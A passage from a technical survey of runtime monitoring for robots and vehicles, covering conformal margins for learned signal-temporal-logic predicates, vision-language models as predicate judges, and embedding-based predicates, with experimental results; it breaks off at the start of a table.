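In the *rolling* design, the network estimates only the current value of each predicate. The monitor stores these estimates and evaluates the formula on them. The experiments use 7 predicates, and the longest rules cover the current step and the 16 before it, so the full history has 7 × 17 = 119 values.

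In the other design, the network estimates the values of whole temporal sub-formulas. One output might be the lowest value of "gap ≥ 10" over the last 8 steps. Hoxha and colleagues call the list of these values the *semantic basis*. They use "always" and "eventually" with windows reaching back 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps, which gives 7 × 2 × 5 = 70 sub-formulas. Engineers can join these with "and" and "or", as in "the robot reached the goal at some point in the last 16 steps, and stayed clear of pedestrians throughout the last 8".

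The semantic monitor can't evaluate the gap rule from these 70 values. In its past form, the rule requires every 2-second window over a longer period to contain a gap of at least 10 metres, but all the windows in the basis end at the present. With one reading a second, engineers could add "eventually" formulas for the earlier windows and join them with "and", but they would have to retrain the network. The rolling monitor can evaluate the rule without retraining if its stored history is long enough.

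The network also receives only the latest four images. If a pedestrian came very close ten steps ago and has since moved away, the semantic monitor has to infer this from the pedestrian's current position, while the rolling monitor still has the estimate it made at the time.

### Why one margin covers every combination

The engineer sets the margin c with conformal prediction. For each held-out episode, the engineer finds the largest amount by which the network overestimated any of the 70 values, then ranks these errors across episodes to choose c for 90% coverage. In a new episode, there is at least a 90% probability that all 70 estimates are at or below the true values once c is subtracted from each.

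Lowering an input can never raise the minimum that "and" takes or the maximum that "or" takes. If a′ ≤ a and b′ ≤ b, then

min(a′, b′) ≤ min(a, b) and max(a′, b′) ≤ max(a, b)

Applying this at each "and" and "or" shows that the value computed from the lowered estimates is at most the true robustness of the whole formula. If that value is zero or more, the monitor certifies that the rule holds. The argument covers all formulas because they all rely on the same event, that no estimate is more than c too high, so the engineer doesn't have to divide the permitted 10% failure rate among them.

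The argument works only for formulas without negation, because a low estimate for "gap ≥ 10" is a high estimate for "gap < 10". An engineer who needs an upper limit on the gap has to add it as a separate predicate.

They also prove that the semantic basis is minimal. Any summary of the history that is enough to compute every formula in the family must determine the values of all 70 sub-formulas, because each sub-formula is itself in the family. The summary therefore can't contain less information than those 70 values. The values are sufficient because every other formula combines them through minimum and maximum.

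"Minimal" refers to the information in the basis, not to the number of outputs. With nine windows instead of five, the basis would have 126 values, more than the 119 in the full history. The proof doesn't show that the basis is easy to estimate from images, and the rolling network has to learn only 7 outputs.

### Adding the margin before or after

The rolling monitor subtracts its margin from each stored estimate before taking minima and maxima over time, while the semantic monitor subtracts its margin from a value that already covers the whole window. The following example shows the difference, using the rule "the gap was at least 5 metres throughout the last 5 seconds", the earlier gaps of 12, 9, 7, 8, 11 and 13 metres, and invented estimates.

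| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value of gap − 5 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Estimate | 7.3 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 8.1 |
| Error | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 1.5 | 0.1 |

The true minimum is 2 and the estimated minimum is 2.4, so a margin of 0.4 on the final result would be enough. A margin that covers the error in every stored estimate has to be 1.5 because of the error at second 4, although the gap was wide then and the error did not affect the result.

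A longer window contains more estimates, so the largest error in it can only stay the same or grow. Suppose each estimate has a 10% chance of being more than 1 metre too high, independently of the others. A margin of 1 metre then covers a single estimate 90% of the time, but covers all 17 estimates in a 16-step window only 17% of the time. To cover all 17 with 90% probability, the margin has to be large enough that each estimate's error exceeds it only about once in 160 times. Errors in successive images are usually related, so the required margin grows more slowly with window length.

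The rolling design could also add its margin after computing the 70 sub-formulas from the stored estimates. An engineer would measure the errors in the sub-formula values on held-out episodes and set the margin from those errors. The proof above would still apply. Hoxha and colleagues report no test of this combination, so their comparison doesn't separate the effect of what the network predicts from the effect of when the monitor adds the margin.

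### The crossroad and the Waymo recordings

In the first experiment, a simulated robot crosses the paths of three pedestrians under a controller designed to keep it safe. The monitor receives overhead images of 64 × 64 pixels, some degraded by fog, compression or noise. Hoxha and colleagues used 5,000 episodes for training, 1,000 for calibration and 500 for testing. The second experiment uses recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, with 50,000 scenarios for training, 1,066 for calibration and 567 for testing. Each scenario lasts 8.8 seconds at ten steps a second, so the longest window covers only 1.6 seconds of the past.

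The table shows results for the rule that front clearance was sufficient throughout the window. Each entry gives the margin, then the share of moments the monitor certified as safe. Under the weaker guarantee, there is a 90% probability that the bound is right at one randomly chosen moment in a new episode. Under the stronger one, there is a 90% probability that it is right at every moment of the episode.

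| Data and window | Baseline, weaker | Rolling, weaker | Semantic, weaker | Rolling, stronger | Semantic, stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossroad, 1 step | 1.36; 86.7% | 0.21; 98.6% | 0.33; 98.9% | 6.67; 53.0% | 5.78; 54.2% |
| Crossroad, 4 steps | 3.76; 55.9% | 0.38; 95.8% | 0.39; 96.7% | 6.67; 49.1% | 5.82; 49.8% |
| Crossroad, 16 steps | 6.68; 36.2% | 2.25; 60.0% | 0.56; 87.4% | 6.67; 36.2% | 5.61; 36.5% |
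| Waymo, 1 step | 2.01; 90.2% | 0.91; 98.1% | 0.81; 98.1% | 4.27; 78.8% | 5.96; 70.7% |
| Waymo, 4 steps | 3.00; 79.2% | 1.64; 91.0% | 0.82; 96.9% | 4.27; 75.4% | 6.36; 64.1% |
| Waymo, 16 steps | 5.49; 46.4% | 2.94; 74.4% | 1.91; 85.5% | 4.27; 65.5% | 8.78; 40.7% |

The rule held at practically every moment in both experiments, so a perfect monitor would certify nearly all of them. Under the weaker guarantee, the semantic monitor comes much closer to this than the rolling monitor does when the window is long.

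The baseline uses the same image encoder and also estimates individual predicate values. It divides the permitted 10% failure rate among all the values in the window and allows for errors in both directions, although only overestimates can cause a false certificate. Much of the rolling monitor's lead over the baseline therefore comes from better statistics rather than better vision.

Under the stronger guarantee, the worst error at any time in an episode determines the margin, so the rolling margin is the same for every window. Hoxha and colleagues write that the rolling monitor regains its advantage over the semantic monitor on both benchmarks. Their figures support this for the Waymo margins. On the crossroad benchmark, however, the semantic monitor has the smaller margin and certifies slightly more moments on every rule they list.

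Hoxha and colleagues also departed from the proof, which describes a single margin, by calculating a separate margin for each formula from stored calibration errors. This takes little computation and no retraining, but each 90% figure then applies to only one formula.

The paper doesn't report the shared margin, but that margin can't be smaller than the margin for any single formula. On the Waymo data, the semantic monitor's margin for one rule that combines three predicates is 4.48. A shared margin would therefore be more than five times the 0.82 margin for front clearance over 4 steps, so the monitor would certify fewer moments.

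The Waymo test is also easier than monitoring from a car's camera. Hoxha and colleagues rendered its images from the recorded tracks, as bird's-eye views of the car and the vehicles around it. A recorded vehicle appears in the image even if the road was dark or a lorry would have hidden it from the driver. The experiment shows that a network can recover distances and similar quantities from a clean diagram of real traffic, but it did not test how well a network would do so from a photograph.

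The method needs the true state for training and calibration, but not during operation. The true state came from the simulator for the crossroad and from the recorded tracks for Waymo.

### How a 90% guarantee allows 31.9% of violations to pass

Front clearance is a weak test of safety because it almost never fails. Hoxha and colleagues report zero false certificates for a lane-change rule that combines front, left and right clearance. But that rule also held at almost every moment, so the monitor had almost no chance to issue one.

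The predicate p_s is a more informative case. At 96% of moments, it had been satisfied throughout the last 4 steps. Under the weaker guarantee, the semantic monitor certified 85.0% of moments. Of these certificates, 98.5% were correct (the precision), but the monitor certified 31.9% of unsafe moments as safe (the false-positive rate).

Out of 10,000 moments, about 400 are unsafe, and the monitor certifies 8,500 as safe. About 128 of those certificates (1.5%) are wrong. These errors are 1.3% of all moments, far below the permitted 10%, but 31.9% of the unsafe ones.

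A monitor could meet the guarantee without using the images. If it always gave zero as the lower bound on robustness, it would certify every moment. The bound would be correct at the 96% of moments when the rule holds, which is more than the required 90%, but the monitor would miss every violation.

A tighter margin can therefore come with more missed violations. On the same rule, the rolling monitor certified 71.9% of moments and passed 10.4% of the unsafe ones, while the baseline certified 30.5% and passed 1.9%. The semantic and rolling margins were almost equal, at 2.11 and 2.25, so the margin alone doesn't explain the threefold difference. One possible reason is that the semantic network learned mostly from safe windows and so overestimates rare low values.

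Under the stronger guarantee, neither monitor certified any unsafe moment in the tests, but both became much less useful on rules that often fail. The predicate p_τ held throughout the last 4 steps at 62% of moments, but the semantic monitor certified only 4.3%. For the rule combining p_s, p_τ and a third predicate, which held at 34% of moments, both monitors certified 0.0%.

### Calibrating on dangerous cases

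Engineers can limit the share of violations that a monitor misses by calibrating it on violations alone. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) does this for a robot that tilts an opaque bottle and must not spill rice. The robot uses a *world model*, a network that predicts how a learned representation of the scene will change when the robot acts. The monitor predicts the probability of a spill and stops the movement if that probability is above a threshold.

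Kim and colleagues used 50 recorded spills to set the threshold so that the monitor would miss about 12% of spills. In 50 new trials with a full bottle, the robot spilled 7 times (14%) whether the monitor used a colour camera alone or also had a touch sensor. When the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, the monitor allowed the movement in 60% of trials with the touch sensor and 18% without it, so the version with less information stopped many more safe movements.

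In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) tested the same kind of calibration on a simulated ball moving through a maze with a randomly placed block. A filter checks each proposed push and brakes if it classifies the push as dangerous. They set a limit of accepting at most 2% of dangerous pushes and calibrated on 598 hazards, each from a separate episode. The table compares filters that use three different learned representations of the same camera images and motion readings.

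| Representation | Hazards accepted | Hazards caused by the block accepted | Safe pushes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model trained without safety labels | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

All three filters stay close to the limit for hazards overall, but two of them accept far more of the hazards that the block causes. The first encoder discards the block even though it is visible in the images. Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was dangerous in one and safe in the other. The filter based on the first encoder gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair. Hoxha and colleagues train their encoder on predicate values, which encourages it to keep the relevant details, but a single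 coverage figure could still hide poor performance on one type of hazard.

A cautious filter can also keep the planner from reaching its goal. The planner succeeded in 72% of attempts without a filter, but in only 39% and 32% with filters on the first two representations. With a filter on the separate safety encoder, the success rate stayed at 72%. The calibration hazards came from random pushes, so the 2% limit doesn't formally apply to the pushes that a planner chooses.

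This calibration is also harder to reuse for new rules, because the engineer has to select each rule's own dangerous moments and set the threshold again. *AnySafe* (2025) instead lets the user change the rule during operation by supplying an image of a situation to avoid.

*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) uses simulators and small physical cars instead of the Waymo data, partly because dangerous cases are hard to find in real recordings. It predicts from raw images whether a vehicle will be safe at a chosen future moment, but does not use rules that extend over time.

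Their accuracy fell quickly as they predicted further ahead. For a simulated racing car that had to stay on the track, eight predictors labelled 17% to 29% of unsafe outcomes as safe when predicting 60 steps ahead, and 34% to 54% at 180 steps. Mao and colleagues conclude that a probability of safety is a more suitable output than a yes or no. For one simple network at 180 steps, calibration reduced the average difference between predicted and observed probability from 14 percentage points to 1. Their guarantee covers the average over a group of images with similar predictions, so the error for an individual image can be much larger.

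### Quantities that the image does not show

A network can't reliably estimate a value that doesn't affect the pixels. Kim and colleagues also tested a robot that held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax rose above 72 °C. A safety controller that used colour and infrared images lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but one trained on colour images alone failed to lift it in 85% of them.

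This would have been hard to detect from overall accuracy. A simple classifier on the colour images correctly labelled 87% of cases as safe or overheated. But when the two classes had equal weight, its accuracy was only 63%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Kim and colleagues then trained a third version, which received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared images during training. It lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The controller had apparently learned that lifting prevents overheating. But it still couldn't measure the temperature, so it lifted the pan earlier than the version with an infrared camera did, and at much more variable temperatures.

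## Can a vision-language model judge whether a predicate holds?

A network trained to estimate predicate values needs new labels and more training whenever a rule mentions a new predicate. A *vision-language model* takes images and text as input and answers in text, so engineers can write the predicate as a question instead, such as "Is the gripper holding the cup?" The monitor sends the question to the model with each camera image, records "yes" as true and "no" as false, and evaluates the temporal formula on the answers. For example, the rule "while the arm is lifting, the gripper must be holding the cup" is

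G ( lifting → holding )

The arm's joint sensors can determine "lifting", and the model determines "holding".

This gives the monitor an open vocabulary. If the engineers later need a rule about spilling, they can write another question instead of training a classifier or defining "spilling" in measurable terms.

When a vision-language model judges whether a gripper is holding a cup, the logic no longer defines what "holding" means. The predicate is true whenever that model outputs "yes" for a specific wording of the question, so a software update or a rephrased question can change the rule while the formula stays the same. A yes or no also has no margin, so the monitor can't compute how close the gripper came to losing the cup. The model also can't distinguish a held cup from a loose one when the two images are identical.

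### Accuracy and time per question

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, built Sentinel, an early monitor of this kind. They gave GPT-4o a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and asked whether the robot was failing. In a simulated task in which two robots close a box, GPT-4o detected 77% of failed runs and raised no alarm in 91% of successful ones. With a single image instead of a video, it raised an alarm in every successful run. On a real robot that pushed a chair, it detected 9 of 10 failures and raised no false alarms in 10 successful runs.

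GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, too long for a rule with a 2-second deadline. Agia and colleagues therefore used it only for failures that develop slowly, such as a robot stalling. A separate, faster check compared the robot's successive action plans to detect erratic movement. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o, so these figures are a poor guide to current models.

Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, trained a smaller model to detect failures, using nearly 31,000 examples from simulation and real robots. Guardian compares images from before and after a step, such as grasping a plate, and classifies the step as a success or a failure. The table shows how often Guardian was correct on three sets of real recordings not used in its training.

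| Model | RoboFail (153 cases) | UR5-Fail (140 cases) | RoboVQA (357 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 77% | 79% |
| GPT-4o with Sentinel's style of prompt | 80% | 76% | 66% |
| Guardian | 86% | 77% | 85% |

On RoboVQA, changing the prompt lowered GPT-4o's score by 13 percentage points, about twice the gap between GPT-4o and Guardian. On the other two datasets, the same change made almost no difference, so engineers can't assume that a prompt that works in one setting will work in another.

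In one case, Guardian reported a successful grasp when the robot had failed to pick up the plate, a mistake that would defeat the rule about lifting. Using several camera views instead of one raised accuracy on such steps from 72% to 83%, averaged over all test sets.

Guardian writes out its reasoning before it answers, which takes 4.3 seconds per question on an H100, a data-centre processor. A version that answers directly takes 0.68 seconds and is almost as accurate, at 81% instead of 83%. It still answers only about three questions every 2 seconds, while an ordinary camera delivers dozens of images in that time.

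Pacaud and colleagues also let the model interrupt a real robot, which then replanned or repeated the step. The robot attempted each of three tasks 20 times under normal conditions and 20 times while a person moved or swapped objects.

| Monitor | Successes, normal | Successes, disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| Same model without failure training | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Guardian | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

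The untrained model helped the robot when something went wrong but worsened its performance otherwise. Pacaud and colleagues attribute this to the model being poor at distinguishing success from failure. An open vocabulary lets engineers skip training a model for each concept, but in this experiment the model still needed training on robot failures in general.

### How errors add up over a run

Suppose the model wrongly answers "no" in 1% of images in which the gripper is holding the cup, and its errors are independent. If the robot lifts the cup over 100 images, the probability of at least one false alarm is

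1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

To keep false alarms below 5% of safe runs, the model could make this error in only about 1 image in 2,000. With an "eventually" rule, errors accumulate in the same way but cause missed violations. If the model wrongly answers "yes" to "Is the cup on the tray?" in 1% of images, a robot that never delivers the cup still passes in 63% of runs of 100 images.

Other rules are less prone to false alarms. The gap rule requires at least one "yes" in every window of three readings, so if a car always keeps its distance, a false alarm occurs only after three wrong answers in a row. Over 100 windows, this happens in about 1 run in 10,000. But if the gap is too small for exactly three readings, a wrong "yes" on any of them hides the violation, which happens about 3% of the time.

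In practice, errors are rarely independent, because successive images show nearly the same scene, with the same lighting and the same hidden finger, and the model receives the same prompt each time. In the extreme case, the model is wrong throughout 1% of runs and right throughout the rest. It still errs on 1% of images, but false alarms occur in only 1% of safe runs, instead of the 63% expected if errors were independent.

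However, correlated errors make missed violations much more likely, as with the detector that keeps missing a dark vehicle on an unlit road. Engineers therefore can't predict a monitor's performance over a run from its accuracy per image, and have to count errors over whole runs, as Agia and colleagues did.

### What voting costs

A monitor can reduce false alarms by taking the majority of the last five answers. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about once in 100,000 votes, so false alarms occur in fewer than 0.1% of safe runs of 100 images. Voting does not correct an error that persists through all five images.

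Majority voting also delays real alarms, because the model must answer "no" three times before the majority changes. At 0.68 seconds per answer, the third answer arrives about 2 seconds after the camera takes the first image of the violation. At 4.3 seconds per answer, it takes about 13 seconds. Even at the faster rate, the monitor misses any violation shorter than 1.36 seconds, because it can't appear in three images. A gripper could lose the cup and catch it again within that time.

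Smoothing effectively changes the rule. A monitor that raises an alarm only after three "no" answers in a row checks `G F[0,2] holding`, with time counted in images, instead of `G holding`. Writing the tolerance into the formula at least lets anyone who reviews the rule see it.

### Using probabilities instead of yes or no

*Towards Neuro-Symbolic Video Understanding* (Choi, Goel and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that searches recordings for scenes that match a temporal formula. A vision model gives a confidence for each proposition in each frame, such as "there is a pedestrian". Instead of reducing these confidences to yes or no, the system converts them into probabilities and builds an automaton with a state for each combination of propositions. A model checker then computes the probability that the frames satisfy the formula.

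Choi and colleagues' 2024 results depended heavily on the vision model. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of retrieved frames that are correct with the share of correct frames retrieved. For "A until B" on Waymo driving recordings, the score ranged from 0.20 with the weakest detector to 0.83 with the best, Mask R-CNN, which recognises a fixed list of classes. On sequences of unrelated photographs, two models that accept free text, CLIP and Grounding DINO, scored below Mask R-CNN on every type of rule. For "A and B", CLIP scored 0.12, compared with 0.85 for Mask R-CNN.

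The experiments support using temporal logic rather than a language model for the temporal reasoning. When Choi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the detections as text and asked it to find the matching frames, its score dropped sharply for videos longer than about 1,000 seconds, while the score with temporal logic stayed steady up to 2,400 seconds.

The automaton treats successive frames as independent, which distorts its probabilities. If a predicate has a 99% probability of holding in each of 100 nearly identical frames, the automaton calculates a 37% probability that it always holds, even though the later frames add almost no new evidence. Choi and colleagues limit this effect by rounding confidences above an upper threshold to 1 and those below a lower threshold to 0. The system also examines each frame separately, so it can recognise a man on a horse but not a man falling off one.

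Two later systems, *NeuS-QA* (2025) and *RT-NeuS* (2026), use a similar method to find the part of a video that answers a question. In *RT-NeuS*, each state stands for several consecutive frames, which gives the model a chance to recognise short events. *Incentivizing Vision Language Models to Search for Long Video Question Answering* (2026) uses temporal formulas to reward a model during training. All three are designed to answer questions about videos, not to give warnings while a machine is moving.

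### Predicates decided by an oracle

Computer scientists can reason about such predicates without knowing how the model works by treating it as an *oracle*, an outside source that answers questions. Huang, Amini and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Testing for Semantic Regular Expressions*, study text patterns that can query a database or a language model, for instance to find lines that mention a city. *Sharp Two-Round Adaptivity and Round Hierarchies for Semantic Regular Expressions* (2026) defines the added operation as

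L(r ∩ ⟨q⟩, O) = { x ∈ L(r, O) : O(q, x) = 1 }

Here r is a pattern, O is an oracle, L(r, O) is the set of strings r matches, and q is a question. The extended pattern matches a string x if r matches x and O answers "yes" to q about x.

The oracle judges the whole string, whereas an STL predicate concerns a single moment. If each symbol in the string were a camera frame, q could test whether the cup slips during a stretch of video, which no single image shows. But 100 frames contain 5,050 stretches. At 0.68 seconds each, checking them all would take 57 minutes, so a practical monitor would have to check only selected stretches.

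These patterns don't negate oracle answers, so changing an answer from "no" to "yes" can create a match but never remove one. If the oracle sometimes fails to detect an event but never reports one that didn't happen, every match is genuine, although the monitor may miss some. The definition also assumes that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question about the same string. A vision-language model that samples its words at random doesn't meet this condition. Pacaud and colleagues turned off random sampling to get repeatable answers, but an update to the model could still change them.

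*Quantitative Monitoring of Semantic Regular Expressions with Oracle-Defined Trace Predicates*, a talk by Huang's co-authors Amini and Raghothaman, applies the idea to monitoring. It is on the Runtime Verification 2026 schedule (*Rose Innovation Hub*, 2026). A proof about such a monitor can show that it combines the oracle's answers correctly, but not that the answers are true.

### Asking the model to write the predicate

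*Code-as-Monitor* (Zhou, Su et al., 2024) queries the model much less often. Before each step of a task, GPT-4o lists the conditions the robot has to maintain and writes a short program to check them. Other software marks the relevant points on the objects and tracks them in three dimensions. For a pan of food, the program might check that the pan tilts by no more than 15 degrees. This is an ordinary predicate, 15 − tilt ≥ 0, with a margin and a definition that an engineer can read.

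They compared this method with DoReMi, which repeatedly queries a vision-language model about the current image. In a simulated tea-pouring task, the robot succeeded in 7 of 40 runs without a monitor, in none with DoReMi and in 16 with the generated programs. Tilt is hard to judge from one image, and DoReMi's errors interrupted the robot. In a block-stacking task, DoReMi also wrongly reported that a block had fallen off the stack, so the robot repeated a completed step.

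These figures measure whether the robot finished its task, not how often the monitor was right. Zhou and colleagues could have counted false alarms and missed failures per run, as Agia and colleagues did, although they think the accuracy of individual judgments does not apply because their program runs continuously. The programs also depend on accurate tracking. In a task that involved placing a book on a shelf, success fell from 65% to 40% when the system had only one camera view.

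### Translating language into STL

A language model can also write the temporal formula. In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) sees this as a way to make monitoring easier to adopt, but warns that people have to check the translations. Participants in Siu and colleagues' experiment judged fewer than half of the specifications correctly, so a quick human review offers limited protection against errors.

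An example in *RT-NeuS* shows how easily a formula can go wrong. It concerns a man who finds tree branches (p₁), strips off the bark (p₂) and uses them (p₃):

( F p₁ ∧ F p₂ ) U p₃

If the formula is meant to say that the man finds the branches, then strips them, then uses them, it fails under the usual definition of "until". Suppose he does these things at steps 1, 2 and 3. "Eventually p₁" must still be true at step 2, but he finds no branches after step 1, so the formula is false. It is true if he does them in the reverse order.

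Even a correctly translated formula needs a way to evaluate its predicates. *STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5.4 to turn instructions into STL formulas that guide and monitor a robot arm. The model chooses from a fixed library of predicates, such as "grasped" and "placed", each with a numerical definition. On 49 simulated tasks with additional requirements, such as deadlines or areas to avoid, the robot completed the task and met every requirement in 80% of cases, compared with 20% for a version without STL. The monitor read the objects' positions directly from the simulator, so this result doesn't show how well it could identify them from images. Tests on a real arm used image segmentation and a depth camera to locate the objects.

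STeP uses a fixed library of predicates so that every predicate remains checkable. The STeP paper lists this as a limitation, because the system can't handle entirely new tasks, and suggests that future versions could let the model propose new predicates. Each new predicate would need either a program that computes it from measured quantities, as in Code-as-Monitor, or a model that judges it from images.

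## Can a predicate be defined by resemblance to reference images?

An engineer who can't define "the gripper is holding the cup" in measurable terms can usually photograph a gripper holding a cup. *Embedding Temporal Logic* (ETL) uses such photographs as reference images. A predicate is true when the current camera image is similar enough to one or more of them, and formulas combine predicates with "always", "eventually" and "until". *Pretrained Embeddings as a Behavior Specification Mechanism* (Kapoor, Hammer and colleagues, 2025) proposed the logic for planning a robot's movements. In 2026, Kapoor and colleagues adapted it for runtime monitoring.

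### Measuring how similar two images are

ETL compares images by their *embeddings* rather than pixel by pixel, because a slight movement of the camera changes almost every pixel. An embedding is a vector, often with hundreds or thousands of numbers, that a neural network called an *encoder* computes from an image. Well-known encoders include CLIP, trained on images with captions, and DINOv2, trained on images alone. Encoders trained in these ways tend to give similar scenes nearby vectors, and ETL relies on this.

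The 2025 paper illustrates this with eight images from a simulated house. DINOv2 placed the views of the fireplace and seating area close together and the views of the dining area in a separate group.

Whether two vectors count as close depends on the distance function. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors, while cosine similarity compares only their directions. For the vectors (1, 0) and (2, 0), the L2 distance is 1, but cosine similarity treats them as identical. In a simulation where a robot had to visit two rooms in order, it reached both when its planner used L2 distance, but only the first when the planner used cosine similarity or L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the vectors' entries. Kapoor and colleagues advise engineers to choose a distance that suits how the encoder was trained.

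### From distances to a verdict

Let z be the embedding of the current image, Z the set of embeddings of the reference images, and d the distance function. The monitor computes the distance to the nearest reference image,

δ(z) = min { d(z, g) : g ∈ Z }

and the predicate is true if δ(z) ≤ ε, where ε is a threshold. Adding a reference image can only lower the minimum, so it makes the predicate true in more situations and never in fewer. An engineer can also replace the minimum with the maximum, which requires the current image to resemble every reference image.

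The robustness of the predicate is ε − δ(z), and formulas combine these values through minimum and maximum, as in STL. In an example from Kapoor and colleagues, the reference images show an object that the gripper has not grasped. The rule requires that the object always remain ungrasped, and the threshold ε is 0.409.

| Frame | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest reference image | 0.327 | 0.374 | 0.403 | 0.427 |
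| Threshold minus distance | 0.082 | 0.035 | 0.006 | −0.018 |

"Always" takes the minimum, −0.018, so the trace breaks the rule. The violation occurs in the fourth frame, when the gripper grasps the object.

Unlike a margin in metres, these margins have no physical meaning. The 2025 paper lists interpreting them as an open problem, for example what a distance of 0.1 between two images would mean. STL's guarantee about small errors carries over in a limited sense. If an embedding moves by at most e in L2 distance, its distance to every reference image changes by at most e, and so does the robustness of any formula. But engineers have no general way to know how far a shadow or a new tablecloth will move the embedding.

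ETL's operators also have no time intervals, so "release the cup within 3 seconds" can't be written in the logic as published, although intervals would be easy to add. After each frame, the monitor has only two possible outputs, +1 if the trace so far satisfies the formula and −1 if it doesn't. For "eventually the cup is on the tray", it outputs −1 from the first frame until the cup arrives, even if the robot is working normally. Kapoor and colleagues treat a negative output as an alert, which suits "always" rules better than "eventually" rules.

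### Two ways to set the threshold

Both methods require recorded runs in which someone has labelled every frame according to whether the predicate is true. The reference images alone can't provide a threshold, because they don't show how much an image can differ from them before the concept no longer applies.

One method chooses the threshold with the highest F1 score on the labelled frames. If TP is the number of correct detections, FP the number of false ones and FN the number of misses, then

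F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Suppose a short run contains six frames:

| Distance | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper is holding the cup | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |

A threshold of 0.30 produces no false detections but misses one of the three true frames, so F1 is 4/5 = 0.80. A threshold of 0.40 finds all three but adds one false detection, so F1 is 6/7 ≈ 0.86. The method uses 0.40 because its F1 is higher.

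The other method uses conformal prediction, with one score per run. The score is the largest distance among the frames in which the predicate is true, which is 0.40 in the example. Any lower threshold would miss at least one true frame in that run. With 40 calibration runs and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 37th smallest score, because 41 × 0.9 = 36.9, which rounds up to 37. If a new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, there is at least a 90% probability that the monitor detects the predicate in every frame of the new run where it is true.

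### What the 90% protects

This guarantee limits how often the monitor misses the concept, but it doesn't limit how often the monitor reports the concept when it is absent. A threshold high enough for every image to qualify would satisfy the guarantee, because the monitor would never miss the concept. The guarantee's implications for a whole rule depend on how the rule uses the predicate.

| Rule | Mistake that the threshold limits | Mistake that it doesn't limit |
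|---|---|---|
| Never C | Missing a violation | Raising a false alarm |
| Eventually A | Reporting that A is still missing after it has happened | Reporting A when it never happened |
| Always A | Raising a false alarm | Missing a violation |

The conformal threshold therefore suits rules such as "never enter the area near the fire". Under "eventually the cup is on the tray", a robot that never delivers the cup can pass if one image along the way looks similar enough to the reference images. Rules of the form "always A", including the one about the ungrasped object, are also vulnerable to false matches. If failing to detect a grasp would be dangerous, the engineer should collect reference images of a *grasped* object, calibrate that predicate and require that it never hold.

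ETL's conformal threshold makes predicates true too often, so for formulas without negation, only a "not satisfied" verdict is reliable. Hoxha and colleagues' certificates err in the opposite direction, so their reliable verdict is "satisfied".

Permitted errors add up across predicates, so calibrating three predicates at 90% each guarantees only 70% for all three together. To guarantee 90% for all three, the engineer could calibrate each at about 96.7%. With 40 runs, this means using the largest score. Forty runs are enough to guarantee 90% for at most four predicates together.

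### The simulated car

Kapoor and colleagues first tested the monitor on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. They generated 100 runs and used 40 for calibration and 60 for testing. The encoder came from a world model trained on images of this environment. A and B are goal areas in two corners, and C is a zone around an obstacle in a third corner. The simulator supplied the car's true position, so they could compare each ETL predicate with an ordinary predicate on distance. Precision is the share of reported frames that are correct, and recall is the share of true frames that the monitor reports.

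| Rule | F1-optimal threshold: F1 | Precision | Recall | Conformal threshold: precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach A | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Avoid C | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Reach A and avoid C | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Reach A, then B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The monitor agreed with the true position in at least 96% of frames, but the F1 scores are more informative because the car was rarely in the areas that matter. The published figures imply that the car was at goal A in only about 5% of frames, so a monitor that never reported the goal would agree about 95% of the time.

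The third row adds no evidence. Its scores are for single frames, and areas A and C don't overlap, so a car at A is outside C. "At A and not at C" is therefore the same condition as "at A", which is why the numbers are identical to the first row's.

The last row shows scores for whole runs, which is an easier test. To detect that the car reached A and later B, the monitor has to recognize only one frame for each, so it can miss many frames and still get the order right.

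The conformal threshold did not always make the monitor more cautious. For the obstacle, where a missed detection is the dangerous error, recall was 0.92 with the conformal threshold and 0.94 with the F1-optimal threshold. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees a minimum probability for a whole run but no improvement over other thresholds. An engineer can use whichever threshold is higher, because raising the conformal threshold never weakens its guarantee. For goal A, the conformal threshold raised recall from 0.83 to 0.93 but lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79, although the project page by Kapoor and colleagues describes the gain in recall as happening "while maintaining precision".

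### Robot arms in simulation

The next experiments used three simulated tasks. In Stacking, a robot arm arranges coloured blocks in a target area, and in Sorting, it pushes them into boxes of the matching colour. In the third task, from the MetaWorld collection, an arm picks up an object and places it elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues compared ETL with two detectors that have no rule and only flag embeddings that look unusual. The table gives F1 scores.

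| Task | ETL, F1-optimal threshold | ETL, conformal threshold | logpZO | PCA-kmeans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
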